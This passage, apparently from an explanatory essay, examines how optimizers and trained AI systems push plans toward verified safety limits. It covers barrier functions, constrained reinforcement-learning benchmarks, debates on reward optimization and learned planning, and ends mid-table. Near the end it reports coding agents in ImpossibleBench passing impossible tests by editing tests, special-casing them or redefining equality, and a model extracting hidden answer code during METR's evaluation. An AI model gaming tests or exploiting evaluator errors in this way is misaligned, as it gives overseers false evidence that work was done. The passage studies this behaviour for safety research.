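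| Fixed margin of 10 degrees | 140 | 140 | 140 | The engineers | A decision to reduce the margin |
| Barrier with μ = 4 | 140 | 144.4 | 148.7 | The planner, by weighing μ against yield | Anything that makes heat more profitable |
| Penalty of 1 point per degree over 150 °C | 150 | 150 | 170 | The planner, by weighing the penalty against yield | The same, and it can lead past the limit |

A fixed margin still leaves some pressure to reduce it. At ten times the price, the operator gives up 4 points for each degree of margin instead of 0.4, so managers have more reason to ask for a smaller one. But they have to ask, and someone can refuse. With a barrier or a penalty, the optimizer reduces the slack itself, and people may notice only if they check the setting.

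### Robustness scores

A specification can also measure how much slack a plan has. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as "the temperature always stays below 150 °C, and at some point it exceeds 130 °C." Each formula has a robustness score as well as a true-or-false value. As *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) explains, a positive score means the signal satisfies the formula, and the size of the score estimates by how much.

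Suppose a batch has five temperature readings: 100, 120, 138, 142 and 135 °C.

1. The slack below 150 °C at each reading is 50, 30, 12, 8 and 15 degrees. "Always" takes the smallest of these, which is 8.
2. The excess over 130 °C is −30, −10, 8, 12 and 5 degrees. "At some point" takes the largest, which is 12.
3. "And" takes the smaller of the two results, so the score is 8.

A score of 8 means that the batch still satisfies the formula if every reading changes by less than 8 degrees, because each minimum and maximum then also changes by less than 8.

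Developers also use robustness scores as rewards for training. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016), a robot policy trained on a robustness score successfully placed a piece of toast in all ten trials, while a policy trained on a comparison reward failed to learn the task. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) presents such rewards as a way to avoid reward hacking, in which a system collects reward by doing something its designers didn't want. A precise formula leaves less room for this than a rough hand-made reward.

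Maximizing the score creates other problems, though. If the formula contained only the temperature limit, the best plan would be to leave the reactor cold, since every degree of cooling raises the score. The requirement to exceed 130 °C prevents this and caps the score at 10 degrees, which the planner reaches with a peak of 140 °C. Other formulas may not have a cap.

The units matter too, because the score may compare slacks measured in different units. Suppose the specification also limits the pressure. Plan A has 8 degrees and 0.5 bar of slack, and plan B has 2 degrees and 0.6 bar. Plan A scores 0.5 and plan B scores 0.6, so a planner that maximizes the score chooses B, giving up 6 degrees of slack to gain 0.1 bar. If the engineers had measured pressure in kilopascals, the pressure slacks would be 50 and 60, the scores would be 8 and 2, and the planner would choose A. *Reinforcement Learning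 With Temporal Logic Rewards* warns that a system may optimize only one badly scaled part of a formula, and recommends normalizing the parts.

One way to compare slacks measured in different units is to divide each by the likely error in that quantity. If the model is typically wrong by 5 degrees and 0.25 bar, plan A's slack is 1.6 typical errors in temperature and 2 in pressure, while plan B's is 0.4 and 2.4. Plan A is then clearly safer, regardless of the unit used for pressure.

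A more general problem is that the world model produces the score, so a planner that maximizes the score is subject to the optimizer's curse. It is safer to use the score as a fixed margin by requiring a minimum value, such as 10, and letting the planner maximize yield.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how fast a system may use up its slack. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) traces the word "barrier" to the penalty functions of optimization, but the two work differently. Here h is a function that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. In the simplest version, the controller may take only actions for which

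ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. A controller can use this as a filter on a planner's commands, and replace any command that breaks the condition.

For the reactor, let h = 150 − t and α = 0.1 per minute. At 100 °C the slack is 50 degrees, so the controller may heat the reactor by up to 5 degrees per minute. The limit falls to 1 degree per minute at 140 °C and 0.1 at 149 °C. If the planner always heats as fast as the condition allows, the slack after T minutes is 50e^(−0.1T), which is 2.5 degrees after half an hour and 0.12 degrees after an hour.

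The slack never reaches zero. The product h·e^(αT) changes at the rate (ḣ + αh)e^(αT), which the condition keeps nonnegative. The product therefore never falls below its starting value, h(0), so h is always at least h(0)e^(−αT). This means a system that starts inside the safe region stays there, a property called forward invariance.

But the condition doesn't set a final distance from the limit. A smaller α only delays the approach. With α = 0.02, the slack after half an hour would be at least 27 degrees, but a reactor that ran for several hours could still end up next to the limit. To keep ten degrees of slack permanently, the engineers have to define h as 140 − t, which is a fixed margin again.

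A gradual approach helps if the danger comes from momentum. Without it, a planner could heat the reactor at full power until 149.9 °C and leave the cooling system no time to respond. Approaching gradually also gives operators time to notice a problem. These benefits depend on the right action being available. *Information Control Barrier Functions* (2024) gives the full definition, which requires that at every point some permitted action satisfies the condition. Suppose that at 148 °C the reaction raises the temperature by half a degree per minute even with the cooling at full power. The condition allows a rise of only 0.2 degrees per minute there, so no action satisfies it, and h = 150 − t isn't a valid control barrier function for that reactor.

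The condition also tolerates some errors in the model. Suppose the reactor heats 0.2 degrees per minute faster than the model predicts. The controller may let the temperature cross 150 °C, but once h is negative, the condition requires the slack to grow in the model. The temperature settles where this required growth offsets the error, at most 0.2/0.1 = 2 degrees above the limit. The engineers could cover the error with a back-off of two degrees. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) establishes a robustness property of this kind for small errors in a system's dynamics.

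This kind of robustness doesn't extend to an error in the limit. If runaway really begins at 147 °C, the controller will bring the reactor past that temperature slowly and smoothly. Even if runaway begins at exactly 150 °C, crossing the limit by two degrees could be just as serious, because the controller uses a model to bring the temperature back down, and that model wouldn't hold during a runaway reaction.

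### Barriers in safe reinforcement learning

Belouadah and colleagues compared twelve training methods on nine simulated control tasks. In five tasks a simulated body had to move forward without going too fast, and in four a vehicle had to navigate around unsafe regions. The cost of an episode measured speeding or time in unsafe regions, and each task limited the average cost to 25. They ran each method five times and averaged the middle half of the results from the end of training.

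Two of the methods use barriers. IPO (Interior-point Policy Optimization) adds a logarithmic barrier to the reward. C-TRPO, an earlier method by Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, limits how much each update can change the policy, using a measure of change that grows without bound as the policy approaches the cost limit. CSPO, which Belouadah and colleagues propose, uses a correction instead of a barrier. It adds the correction when the policy violates the limit and scales it to how sharply the cost responds to changes in the policy.

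IPO finished above the cost limit in eight of the nine tasks, and C-TRPO in three. CSPO finished below it in all nine. The table gives the reward for four of the tasks, with the cost in brackets.

| Task | IPO | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" | 3,124 (26.6) | 3,043 (18.0) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| One-legged hopper | 186 (27.1) | 1,597 (23.2) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| Point robot reaching goals | 23.4 (27.5) | 19.3 (24.8) | 23.8 (23.7) |
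| Car pressing buttons | 1.13 (34.7) | 0.65 (34.8) | 0.70 (23.4) |

A logarithmic barrier in an exact calculation would never allow a violation. In training, however, the barrier acts on a cost estimated from samples, and each update changes the policy by a finite amount. One update can carry the policy over the limit, where the logarithm is undefined and can't push it back. Belouadah and colleagues also note that IPO has to start from a policy within the limit. These are probably the main reasons for IPO's poor record, though the study didn't test them separately. The inventors of the winning method also ran the comparison, and such results can depend heavily on how well each method was tuned.

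Most of IPO's violations were modest, at 28.6 or less in six of the eight tasks, against a limit of 25. That is reassuring if the limit is cautious, but much less so if harm begins there. C-TRPO stayed within the limit in all five movement tasks but exceeded it in three of the four navigation tasks.

Milosevic and colleagues object to fixed barriers for a different reason. A fixed barrier keeps the policy short of the limit even at the end of training, so the policy earns less reward than the best permitted one. They call this difference a bias and design their method, C3PO, to remove it. In C3PO the barrier recedes as the policy approaches. Each update may use only a set share of the remaining slack, 5 per cent in their experiments, and the method penalizes any update that would use more. This resembles a control barrier function, except that it limits the approach per training round rather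 than per minute. After 100 updates that each use the full 5 per cent, only 0.6 per cent of the original slack would remain.

C3PO finished below the same cost limit in six of eight tasks, with costs of 37.9 and 53.4 in the other two. In the hopper task, it earned a reward of 1,674 at a cost of 9.9, while a standard method that adjusts its penalty during training earned 240 at a cost of 38.8. Milosevic and colleagues argue that a policy can get stuck at the limit with a poor reward if it gets there too early, so staying away from the limit for most of training can improve the final result.

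That is a good reason to use a barrier in training, but it concerns how the policy approaches the limit. A designer who wants the finished policy to stay some distance from the limit needs the slack that C3PO removes, and has to add it by setting a stricter limit.

### What the distance should measure

A graded proof can certify that a plan has at least 8 degrees of slack according to the world model. The proof doesn't depend on any judgement about the model's accuracy. If engineers later find that the model may be wrong by 6 degrees, the plan is still acceptable without a new proof. If they find that it may be wrong by 9, they know which plans to withdraw. With a pass/fail certificate for the 150 °C limit, they would have to reopen every proof.

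This works only if the slack is in a quantity whose likely error people can estimate. Temperature is a good choice for the reactor because the engineers know roughly how far off the estimated runaway temperature may be. A probability is a worse choice. Suppose the specification allows a runaway risk of one in 10,000 and a plan has a risk of one in 20,000 under the engineers' distribution. That factor of two corresponds to less than one degree of temperature, so if the model's limit is one degree too high on average, the plan no longer meets the specification.

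The slack also has to shrink predictably as the error grows. In Kouhia and colleagues' optimized column, a tilt too small to see would use up all of a 10 per cent slack in the load, so the useful measure is the largest tilt at which the column can still carry its load. For Doyle's controllers, the slack should likewise be measured in the gain.

The number of independent failures a program can survive may be a useful measure of its distance from harm, which has no obvious definition for programs. For example, a specification could require that no program can write to another's memory even if any one run-time check fails. An optimizer that removes redundant checks to save time would then have to leave at least one spare. This requirement protects against a single faulty check, but not against a hardware fault that disables all the checks together.

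## How hard different kinds of AI planner search

An exact maximizer chooses a plan at the verified limit whenever performance keeps improving up to that limit. But many AI planners compare only a few of the plans that the verifier would accept, and some compare none.

Suppose a language model proposes reactor settings by imitating cautious operators. Its proposals average 125 °C, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The verifier accepts everything up to 150 °C, but the true runaway temperature is 147 °C. About 0.8 per cent of the proposals fall between 147 and 150 °C, so they are false acceptances. A developer could build any of these planners around the model:

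| Planner | What it compares | Score | Use of the verifier's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | Nothing | None | Accepts or rejects the plan |
| Retries | Nothing | None | A rejection leads to another attempt |
| Best-of-N | N complete plans | Performance, or an estimate of it | Removes rejected plans before the choice |
| Tree search | Partial plans | Predicted final performance | Can rule out every plan with the same beginning |
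| Exact solver | All permitted options, mostly without listing them | The objective as written | Often none, because the problem already contains the limits |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | Past attempts, during training | Reward | Can change the policy during training |

### Comparing samples and partial plans

A single sample has a 0.8 per cent chance of being a false acceptance. Retrying hardly changes this, because the verifier accepts more than 99 per cent of the model's proposals. Best-of-N picks the accepted sample with the highest yield, so it returns an unsafe setting whenever its samples include a false acceptance. The risk is 7 per cent with ten samples and 54 per cent with a hundred.

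A planner that draws N samples is at most N times as likely to return a given plan as one that draws a single sample, because it can only return a plan it has drawn. A developer who knows how often the model proposes false acceptances can therefore limit the risk of returning one by limiting N. The risk depends as much on what the model proposes as on the number of samples. In an earlier example, the risk was 46 per cent for a planner that drew ten temperatures evenly from 100 to 150 °C.

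Tree search can find rare plans with far fewer evaluations than random sampling. Suppose a reactor starts at 100 °C and a plan has ten steps, each of which either heats it by 5 degrees or leaves its temperature unchanged. Only one of the 1,024 possible plans reaches 150 °C. Twenty random plans have a 2 per cent chance of including it. A tree search that compares the two options at each step by their predicted final yield finds it after 20 evaluations.

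As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero uses a neural network to suggest moves and predict who will win. Its tree search spends more time on moves that the network strongly suggests or that have a good predicted result. The engine then plays the move that the search visited most often, rather than simply the one with the highest score. A longer search usually concentrates more of its visits on the move with the best predicted result, so the optimization pressure increases with computing time.

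### Planners that use the verdicts

A planner can also search hard with few attempts if it uses rejections to choose later attempts. Suppose it has been told that hotter settings yield more, but not that the verified limit is 150 °C. It tries 110 °C, which passes, and 180 °C, which fails. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the hottest accepted setting and the coolest rejected one. The verifier accepts 145 °C, rejects 162.5 and 153.75, and accepts 149.4. After six attempts, the planner is within a degree of the limit. The best of six random settings between 100 and 150 °C would average about 143 °C.

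This planner received only a yes or no each time. If the verifier had also reported that 180 °C was 30 degrees too hot, the planner could have gone straight to 150 °C. Detailed feedback saves computing time, so developers have good reason to provide it. But it also shows the planner exactly where the limit is, which makes the number of attempts a poor measure of search pressure.

### Calling a solver

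A language model may do very little searching itself but pass the problem to an exact solver. Suppose it writes "maximize yield subject to a temperature of at most 150 °C" and returns the solver's answer. If yield rises with temperature up to that limit, the answer is 150 °C, even though the model made only one attempt. Any tendency toward caution in the model affects the result only if the model writes it into the problem, for example as a limit of 140 °C.

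This also affects variables that nobody thought to mention. A model that imitates operators would probably leave the scrubber running, because operators always do. A solver that receives only the yield and the temperature limit will switch it off, as in the earlier example. The model might detect the mistake when it reads the solver's answer, but only if it checks for something the problem left out.

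A developer therefore can't infer how hard a planner searches from the language model alone. It depends on the whole process, including any program the model calls and any code it writes to search for a plan.

### Pressure from training

A policy trained by reinforcement learning may produce only one plan when used, but training has already compared many attempts. The online essay *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes this optimization during training from the optimization an agent does when it acts. After release, an agent does only the second kind unless it keeps learning.

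Suppose a reactor policy initially chooses 150 °C once for every 99 times it chooses 140 °C. Each round of training raises the odds of choosing 150 °C, which gives the higher yield, by 10 per cent. After 100 rounds, the policy chooses 150 °C more than 99 per cent of the time, so a single sample from it is almost as close to the limit as a solver's answer.

Training can also teach a model the results of explicit search. Leela's training games use tree search, and its policy learns to match how often the search visited each move. Sandmann and colleagues compare this with reinforcement learning for language models that reason step by step, where training reinforces the chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. If a verifier decides which answers are correct, training can also reinforce the reasoning behind answers the verifier wrongly accepted.

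But this pressure applies only to situations that occurred in training. If operators lower the verified limit from 150 to 140 °C, a solver immediately moves to 140 °C, but the trained policy may keep proposing 150 °C until someone retrains it. If a software update makes the verifier accept 170 °C, the solver will use the extra range immediately, while the policy may never propose anything above 150 °C.

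### Is one maximizing stage enough?

Yudkowsky argues that one maximizing step anywhere in a planner can decide which acceptable plan it picks, as in Arbital's example of the flooded workplace. If he is right, strong optimization pressure is hard to keep out of a planner. The reactor operator, for example, needs a yield of only 80 per cent and would accept any temperature from about 131 to 150 °C. If the component that suggests settings minimizes batch time, and hotter batches finish sooner, it will suggest 150 °C. The planner then ends up at the limit even though its final decision involves no maximization.

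A system that isn't a maximizer may still build one. If it only needs a good enough result, creating a second system that maximizes the score may be an easy way to get it. Arbital concludes that an instruction not to try too hard would have to apply to every part of the planner and to anything the planner creates, and that nobody knows how to write one.

The argument depends on which options the maximizing stage compares and how it scores them. If the component minimized heating costs instead of batch time, it would suggest 131 °C, leaving the planner 19 degrees of slack. A stage that compares only three similar plans has little effect, however it scores them. One maximizing stage is enough to push a plan to the edge of the safe set only if it searches a wide range of options, its score favours dangerous ones, and no later stage corrects its choice. An exact solver that maximizes yield may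 well meet all of these conditions. It is less clear whether a trained network contains such a stage.

### Turner's argument about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputes the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximize reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Such a reactor controller would rather tamper with the yield meter than produce a high yield that the meter failed to record.

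Turner's main premise is that reward changes an agent by strengthening the calculations that led to the reward. If a robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the calculations that made it recognize rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later discover that a button controls its reward, but it has no reason to press the button unless training has already made it care about reward.

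He also argues that selecting agents for high reward doesn't specifically select agents that want reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object present. Training then selects equally for agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people make that their overriding aim.

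Some learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the most reward, but the proofs require conditions such as trying every action in every state. Turner points out that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

In a comment on the essay, Christiano agrees that trained policies probably don't purely optimize anything. But he expects training to favour choosing actions for their expected reward, because an agent that understands the world well will usually earn more that way than by just trying to complete the task. He thinks an agent would learn to pursue the task instead only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes replies that other parts of the training algorithm may favour a policy that earns slightly less. Lukas Finnveden finds Turner's view less plausible when human ratings provide the reward, because an agent could then nearly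 always get slightly higher ratings by working out what the raters will like.

This disagreement matters less for a planner with a verified limit, because a trained planner could operate at the edge even if Turner is right about what trained agents want. A controller can learn to heat the reactor to 149.9 °C because that earned the most reward in training, without caring about reward.

The two views' predictions differ more in new situations. If the verifier starts accepting 170 °C by mistake, a controller that maximizes reward should use the new setting as soon as it recognizes the opportunity, while one that follows habits from training should keep the reactor near 150 °C. Turner's essay deals mainly with training methods that adjust a policy directly, without an explicit model of the world. It barely covers planners that use a world model to search for the highest score every time they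 run.

### Searching for an evaluator's mistakes

Turner is more worried about planners with an explicit search. He argues against AI systems in which one part grades plans and another searches only for plans that will get high grades. His example is a mother who wants her son to work hard. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. While he was young, the two aims would look similar. If he became far more intelligent than her, the second aim would lead him to look for ways to mislead her.

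The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and Turner doubts that any grader could judge all of them correctly. He thinks people avoid the worst of this problem because they consider only a few plans. A person who wants a good outcome also has a reason to avoid lines of thought that might mislead them.

Turner agrees that strong search against an imperfect evaluator is dangerous, which supports the worry about exact maximizers. But he disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether capable AI systems have to work this way. If Turner is right, a highly capable planner could choose good plans without searching all the options for the highest score.

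But considering only three plans isn't enough to make a planner safe, because an earlier process chose those three from an enormous number of possibilities. If training selected that process for high yield, all three may be close to the limit. A company may also prefer a planner that searches more widely if it earns more money.

Turner's grader gives a score, while a verifier gives only a pass or a fail. A planner therefore gains less by searching for the verifier's mistakes, but in the reactor example it still finds one because hotter settings yield more.

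Relying on the planner to have the right goals would also give up a guarantee that holds no matter how the system was produced, because a verifier can't check a planner's goals from its plan.

### Why training stops short of the maximum

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that no realistic training process produces an exact maximizer of its objective. They divide the shortfall into three parts:

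1. Approximation error arises because the network can't represent the ideal rule.
2. Estimation error arises because training uses limited data.
3. Optimization error arises because training doesn't find the best network for those data.

For example, suppose the ideal rule for running the reactor yields 87.5 per cent on average. The best rule that the network can represent yields 87.2. The network that fits the training data best yields 86.8 on new batches, but training stops early with a network that yields 86.5. The three errors are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 percentage points, for a total of 1.0.

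Maier and colleagues treat each error as zero or positive, but optimization error can be negative, because a network sometimes does better on new cases when training stops early. Even so, the total can't be smaller than the approximation error, so a network that can't represent the ideal rule will still do worse than that rule.

This is a good reason to doubt that a trained policy will stop exactly at the limit, but it doesn't show that the policy will leave a useful margin. A planner can be measurably worse than the best one and still be very close to the edge. For example, a controller that always used one setting and yielded 86.5 per cent would run at about 147 °C. By the engineers' original estimate of the model's error, that setting has a 26 per cent chance of being unsafe.

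Maier and colleagues nevertheless recommend limiting how strongly developers optimize general-purpose AI systems. Training can push a system far towards a flawed objective without reaching the objective's maximum. More optimization can then help or harm, depending on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail, as in the earlier results on Goodhart's law. Maier and colleagues think harm is a plausible default, because human preferences are complicated and an error can grow in any of the many respects the objective leaves out. Since nobody can tell in advance when the harm will begin, they suggest stopping training early or restricting the network's size.

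The case for a limit is weaker than the case against exact maximization. The mathematical results behind it cover particular families of probability distributions, and nobody knows whether real objectives behave similarly. It is also hard to choose a limit without knowing where the danger starts. Limiting the training of a language model does little if the model can then call an exact solver.

### Planning inside trained networks

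Researchers have also looked for search inside neural networks. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's network without its tree search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one didn't.

They tested whether the network uses information about the player's following move. For each puzzle, they replaced the network's internal values for one square with values from a slightly altered position. Replacing the values for the square where the following move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a 50 per cent probability to 13 per cent. Most other squares had a much smaller effect. In over a tenth of the puzzles, removing a single connection between the squares of the two moves would have lowered a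 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less. A simple program could also read the following move from the network's internal values with 92 per cent accuracy.

These tests show that the network looks ahead along the best line of play, but a maximizer would also have to compare that line with others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

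*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an agent playing Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, forms internal plans. The agent had no explicit world model, but it built its plans in several steps before acting on them. When the researchers altered these plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. A policy can therefore learn to plan without being given a search algorithm.

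Language models also show simple planning. Before writing "a" or "an", a model has to know something about the next word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) identified internal features that represent this planned word. Switching them off made the models worse at choosing the article. The effect was much weaker when the researchers blocked the route through the features that choose between "a" and "an", which suggests that the planned word influences the choice of article. Such features were seldom active in smaller models, but many were active in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3. This is evidence that planning becomes more common in larger models, but planning one word ahead is much simpler than maximizing performance over a whole plan.

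The clearest evidence against exact maximization comes from Sandmann and colleagues, who worked out which move the Leela network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, it had the correct move at an intermediate layer but chose a different one at the end. These cases weren't rare, since the network solved 23,601 puzzles chosen by similar criteria.

Look-ahead still worked in the puzzles where the network switched moves, but the later layers favoured safer-looking moves. The network also estimates the chance of winning from any position, and in 97.0 per cent of these puzzles its estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. A planner that maximized this estimate would have chosen a different move in those cases. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal values so that it gave less weight to the opponent's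 threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

Tree search had an even larger effect. When the researchers ran the search that Leela uses in training, the correct move received the most visits in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. The network's bias toward cautious moves, which had outweighed its look-ahead in a single pass, had little influence on the final choice once the network guided a search.

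The study covered only one chess network, and the network's caution was a mistake in these puzzles. In a reactor, similar caution might keep a planner safely below a limit that was set too high. But if a developer tests the planner using a single forward pass and then adds tree search to improve yield, the search could remove that protection without any change to the network, the specification or the verifier.

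## What trained systems do at the limits set for them

Trained systems that must maximize performance under a safety constraint most often use reinforcement learning with a cost limit. Developers define a cost alongside the reward, such as 1 for every moment a robot spends in a hazardous area. The training algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost per episode is at most a limit d.

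The limit d applies to the average cost per episode. If d is 25, a policy with a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half complies.

### How the multiplier finds the limit

Most of these methods use a Lagrangian update. The policy maximizes

reward − λ(cost − d),

where the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. After each change to the policy, training also updates the price:

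λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

In the reactor, the constrained quantity is the temperature, and its limit is 150 °C. For a given λ, the best temperature is 180 − 100λ. The planner starts at λ = 0 and chooses 180 °C, 30 degrees above the limit. With η = 0.005, λ rises to 0.15, and the next choices are 165, 157.5 and 153.75 °C. The temperature approaches 150 °C as λ approaches 0.3, the multiplier from the KKT conditions. With η = 0.018, λ overshoots 0.3, and the planner chooses 180, 126, 169 and 135 °C before slowly settling.

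The update stops changing λ only when the cost equals the limit, or when λ is zero and the cost is below the limit. If the cost is below the limit while λ is positive, λ keeps falling until optimizing for reward pushes the cost back up. Training therefore settles well below the limit only if extra cost would bring no extra reward, or if training fails to find the policy that would earn more.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the Lagrangian update as a feedback controller that regulates the cost. The controller can only penalize cost or stop penalizing it, so when the cost climbs back to the limit, the reward is raising it. Costs near the limit therefore result from the reward as well as the algorithm.

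Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, give the same explanation for why costs often oscillate around the limit during training. Their remedy is to pull the policy towards a nearby, lower-cost action during training whenever a learned estimate puts the policy's cost above the limit. They report far fewer violations and smaller oscillations. The pull stops once the estimated cost is within the limit, so it steadies the policy without requiring a margin below the limit.

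### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks for testing such methods. Robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Ray, Achiam and Amodei used 18 of these environments in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25, so a robot could do something unsafe in 2.5 per cent of its steps on average.

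The researchers trained each method three times per environment. The table compares the results with PPO, a standard training algorithm that ignored the cost. The violation is the average cost above the limit, as a share of the same figure for PPO.

| Method | Reward | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian update | 24% | 2.6% |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian update | 33% | 1.8% |
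| Constrained Policy Optimization | 78% | 59% |

The two Lagrangian methods roughly kept to the limit but gave up most of the reward. Constrained Policy Optimization, which recalculates its penalty at each update, did not satisfy the constraint, and Ray and colleagues think approximation errors were the reason.

The violation measure is zero for any cost below the limit of 25, so it doesn't distinguish a cost of 24 from a cost of 2. Costs that fluctuate around 25 would produce a small positive average, but so would a few runs far above the limit. The averages therefore don't show how close to the limit the policies settled.

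Ray and colleagues did not reward slack, on the grounds that a safety requirement usually has a saturation point. They argue that the limit marks this point, and that lowering the cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer. This is a good argument for constraints over fixed penalties, but it assumes that the designers set the limit correctly.

### A larger benchmark

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method ten times per task and kept the limit of 25. PPO with a Lagrangian update ended within the limit in 96 per cent of the 24 task versions, compared with 12 per cent for PPO without a constraint.

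For three of the methods, including the Lagrangian one, the cost stayed close to the limit under most training settings, while the reward varied a great deal. The Lagrangian method adapted in every task when the limit was changed to 15 or 35. The reward fell much more when the limit was lowered by 10 than it rose when the limit was raised by 10. The reactor's yield responds to its limit in the same way.

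Belouadah and colleagues' method, described earlier, also finished just below a limit of 25 in three of the four tasks in their table, but far below it in the fourth, the hopper task.

CRAX has exceptions too. In two of the easiest task versions, even PPO without a constraint stayed within the limit, so the limit had no effect on the best policy. In two others, a Lagrangian version of a different algorithm, SAC, settled at costs of 5.4 and 0.4 and earned less reward than the Lagrangian version of PPO, which used most of the allowed cost. SAC probably stayed below the limit because training had not found the better policies, and a stronger training method might close the gap.

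Results also depend on where training starts. In the hardest version of a walking task, policies trained from scratch were overly conservative and left much of their allowance unused, while policies that started from an unconstrained policy used more of it and got higher reward. In a reaching task, however, starting from an unconstrained policy left all but one of the methods above the limit.

These averages are uncertain. With ten runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 5 per cent either side of the mean in the easiest tasks and about 30 per cent in the hardest, averaged over methods and over both reward and cost. At a mean cost of 25, 30 per cent is 7.5 units, and the cost of a single run varies more than the mean of several. With three runs, the number used in the Safety Gym study, the interval averaged 40 per cent. So a mean cost just under the limit is weak evidence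 that any particular trained policy is within it.

### When the policy trains on a learned model

In most of these experiments the policy learns directly from the simulator, so errors in a world model cannot affect it. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2021), Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner instead trained the policy largely on predictions from a learned model, which is closer to the case of a verified plan.

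They prove that a new policy is safe if

current cost + predicted change in cost + allowance for error ≤ d.

The allowance is a margin that would keep the policy some distance from the limit. It grows with the model's largest error and with the size of the change in policy. But nobody can calculate the largest error over all states and actions, and the allowance could be large enough to block most improvements. The practical algorithm therefore drops the allowance from the cost constraint and instead limits how far each update may change the policy and how much several learned models may disagree on average.

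A model's low average error doesn't ensure that a policy pushed to the limit by an optimizer will stay within it, and models trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. But in simulated walking tasks, the method kept to the limit about as well as methods without a learned model, with 10 to 20 times less data. The lack of a margin did little visible harm there, perhaps because the algorithm kept correcting its model with real data collected near its current policy. A planner with a fixed world model would not get that correction.

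### Coding agents and impossible tests

Language-model agents often work under a different kind of limit, an automatic check that accepts or rejects their output. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tests what coding agents do when no honest solution can pass. It uses 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairing real software, and 103 harder but self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench, with the tests altered to contradict the written task.

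In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers to the same question. The agents had instructions to follow the written task, leave the tests alone and stop if the tests were faulty. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking the instructions, so the cheating rate is the share of programs that passed.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

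Every program the tests accept in this experiment is a false acceptance. The experiment therefore measures how often an agent finds and submits one when no correct program can pass. It can't show how often an agent would choose a false acceptance over a correct program that also passes.

The rates depended heavily on the set-up. These figures are for the conflicting versions:

| Change | Model | Tasks | Cheating rate |
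|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instead of loose instructions | GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 92% to 1% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | o3 | LiveCodeBench | over 85% to 33% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 66% to 54% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench | 55% to 50% |
| An option to hand the task to a human | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 54% to 9% |
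| An option to hand the task to a human | o3 | SWE-bench | 49% to 12% |
| Several attempts with feedback instead of one | Average of all models | SWE-bench | 33% to 38% |

The option to hand over the task resembles a Seldonian algorithm's "no solution found" answer. This option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and stopped the agents from editing the tests, but it did not stop them from cheating in other ways.

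Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more often. But two newer Claude models cheated less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so greater capability doesn't always lead to more cheating. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

### One model, three time horizons

Trained systems also take shortcuts in tasks that have a legitimate solution. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a disallowed strategy. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

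| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
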